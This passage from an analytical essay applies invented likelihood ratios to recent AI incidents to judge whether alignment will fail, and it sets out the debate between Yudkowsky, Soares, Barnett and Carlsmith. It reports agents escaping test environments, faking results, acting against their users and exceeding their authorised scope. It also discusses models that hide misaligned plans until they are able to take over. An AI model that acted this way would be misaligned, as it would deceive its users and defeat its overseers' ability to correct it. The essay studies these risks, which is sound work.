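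Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident this serious had a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2026 if developers won't solve alignment in time, and a 30% chance if they will. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the attack doubles the odds that the premise is true. Someone who gave the premise a 30% chance before July would go from odds of 30:70 to 60:70, or a probability of about 46%. If 2026 had passed without such an incident, the same numbers would have lowered the estimate to about 20%. Carlsmith's complaint is, in effect, that people raise their estimate after an incident but don't lower it when none happens.

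An optimist would choose different numbers, because a persistent model, a set of impossible tasks and a badly isolated computer might lead to an attack like this however hard alignment turns out to be. If the chances were 50% and 45%, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the attack would raise 30% only to 32%. Cotra's surprise doesn't settle which numbers are better, since an event can be surprising and still be about equally likely on both views.

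### A shelved model, ten mitigated failures and a "low" risk

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had said in August that it was creating training to keep models within their tasks and permissions, and that it was already building many of its advances in alignment into its next models. If GPT-6.1 Astra had received this training, its test results suggest that the problem is hard to fix, at least quickly. The optimistic reading is that OpenAI found the fault in testing and shelved the release because of it, whereas companies in the scenarios tend to release such models anyway when under pressure from rivals. The decision is therefore some evidence about how companies behave, but only weak evidence about how hard alignment is.

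In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that Anthropic's automated researchers (AI systems that do research) had mitigated all ten failures they targeted. This bears directly on MIRI's doubt that AI could do much of the alignment work. If AI systems can already reduce known faults in other systems, alignment research may soon speed up greatly.

But developers can only target failures they know about, and nobody has noticed the failures in the disaster stories, such as Agent-4's secret plans for its successor. Mitigating a failure also doesn't necessarily eliminate it, and a perfect score may mean that the targets were fairly easy. The result is probably more likely in a world where developers solve alignment in time, but it wouldn't be very surprising in a world where they don't.

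Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports its tests of the model, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". This should reassure people about using Opus 5.5, but it is less relevant to the premise. The risk can be low because the model is well behaved or because it couldn't do much harm if it weren't. Even someone who expects alignment to fail eventually would expect many earlier models to be low-risk. Anthropic is also assessing its own product, though it has published worrying results about its models before.

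Here is how two readers might score these four observations. All the ratios are invented, and a ratio below 1 lowers the probability that alignment will fail:

| Observation | Worried reader | Reassured reader |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Ten failures mitigated | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| "Low" risk rating | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| All four multiplied | 2.96 | 0.43 |
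| A starting probability of 30% becomes | 56% | 16% |

Both readers start at 30% and agree on whether three of the four observations, including the attack, are good or bad news. They still end up far apart because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the ratios. But they could argue about one row at a time, which would be more useful than arguing about the final percentages.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the observations are independent, which can cause large errors when the list of incidents is long. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. If each case had a ratio of only 1.2 and all were independent, together they would raise a probability of 30% to more than 99.9%, which is absurd.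 Many of the cases probably have the same few causes, so a second example of a model faking its results adds much less evidence than the first. METR was also collecting failures, and nobody keeps a similar list of cases in which agents followed instructions.

### What the grades for AI 2027 measure

The AI Futures Project found that AI progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace predicted in its scenario AI 2027, and later put the figure at "more like 75%". This is a proper test of the project's capability forecasts, because it published them in advance and they could have been badly wrong.

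The grades provide little evidence about alignment, because the project would have earned the same grades for pace if every model released in 2025 had been perfectly aligned. Its most important claim about alignment is that Agent-4 is misaligned in September 2027, which nobody can check yet because AI development hasn't reached that stage. Forecasting how fast AI improves is a different skill from forecasting what goals it will have, so the project's fairly good record on capabilities is not a strong reason to trust it more on alignment.

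The pace of AI progress matters a little for the version of the premise in which developers run out of time. AI 2027 came out in April 2025, 30 months before its committee votes on Agent-4. At 75% of the predicted pace, those 30 months of progress would take 40 months, moving the vote to the summer of 2028, and at 65% they would take about 46, moving it to early 2029. This estimate is crude because progress in the story speeds up as AI takes over the research. An extra 10 to 16 months would help a lot if researchers were close to solving alignment, but hardly at all if they needed decades.

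### Does evidence from weaker systems carry over?

All of this evidence comes from systems that can't take over the world, while the premise is about systems that might. Yudkowsky and Soares think this gap is the central difficulty, because engineers can test their methods only on an AI that is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. The methods then have to work on the first try with a more powerful AI, when a mistake would be fatal.

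*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* argues that an AI's behaviour will change as it becomes more capable, and that training it while it is young has little bearing on what it pursues once it matures. It compares this with evolution, noting that birth rates collapsed once people had invented birth control. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that lessons from current models may stop applying when AI systems start to modify themselves or somebody invents a new kind of AI.

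Barnett and colleagues don't see a sharp line between AI that is easy to switch off and AI that could take over the world. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to go through a similar stage, in which people could observe and correct problems. They think this kind of correction has worked so far, because models became far easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

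They also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every number in the AI's network. They think human learning is a closer parallel. For example, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that developers have much less precise control than this suggests, because training adjusts all those numbers by a simple rule that developers choose largely by seeing what works.

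A gradual transition helps only if the important faults show up during it. S.K. points out that no current model could survive without people, so a model that would take over if it could has no reason to try yet. Its good behaviour now would be weak evidence of what it would do later. S.K. also mentions that in AI 2027, OpenBrain improves its systems step by step and still misses Agent-3's misalignment, because nobody can read the model's reasoning. The story shows how patching can fail, but it isn't evidence. The Hugging Face attack is more encouraging, because people could read what the agents were thinking, at least afterwards.

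Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He doubts that developers need to align a superintelligence directly. He thinks they need AI systems somewhat more capable than today's that follow instructions safely and can help make the next ones safe. Evidence about each generation would then have to apply only to a slightly more capable one. He compares these systems to image-recognition programs, which are reliable enough to use even though they make some mistakes no human would make. But he accepts that each generation must behave well the first time it really matters, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have strange drives.

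Short steps can still add up to a large risk. If each step had a 95% chance of going well (another invented figure), ten independent steps would all go well only about 60% of the time. Carlsmith's plan works better if each generation makes the next step safer, and worse if an unnoticed fault passes from one generation to the next.

We can put the disagreement into the same kind of arithmetic. Suppose that developers have got today's models to behave well. If lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones, there was a 20% chance of this in a world where alignment fails and an 80% chance in a world where it succeeds. If the lessons don't carry over, the chance was 50% in both worlds. The effect on someone who starts at 30% then depends on how likely they think it is that the lessons carry over:

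| Chance that lessons carry over | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.54 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 28% |

Yudkowsky and Soares are close to the bottom row and Barnett and colleagues are closer to the top, so they can agree on how well today's models behave and still draw very different conclusions. With these numbers, seeing models behave badly would also move a reader in the bottom row only slightly, from 30% to about 33%. If the behaviour of weak systems is almost no evidence about superintelligence, then the six kinds of misbehaviour and the Hugging Face attack are almost no evidence about it either.

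Pessimists have a fairly good answer to this. Developers who can't control weak systems are unlikely to control strong ones, but success with weak systems doesn't guarantee success later. So it can be reasonable to treat a failure as stronger evidence than a success. Success is still some evidence, just as a student who passes arithmetic is more likely to pass calculus than one who hasn't taken the test. A failure is also weaker evidence when it results from carelessness. OpenAI left some of its safeguards off in July, so the attack didn't test the best the company could do.

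Researchers can test how well lessons carry over from one generation of models to the next by identifying what caused a fault in one model, fixing it, and predicting in writing how the next model will behave. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. That access would make such predictions easier. It would be good evidence for Barnett and colleagues if the predictions kept coming true as models became much more capable, and for Yudkowsky and Soares if fixes kept failing on the next model. However, nobody can safely run the same test on the first system able to take over.
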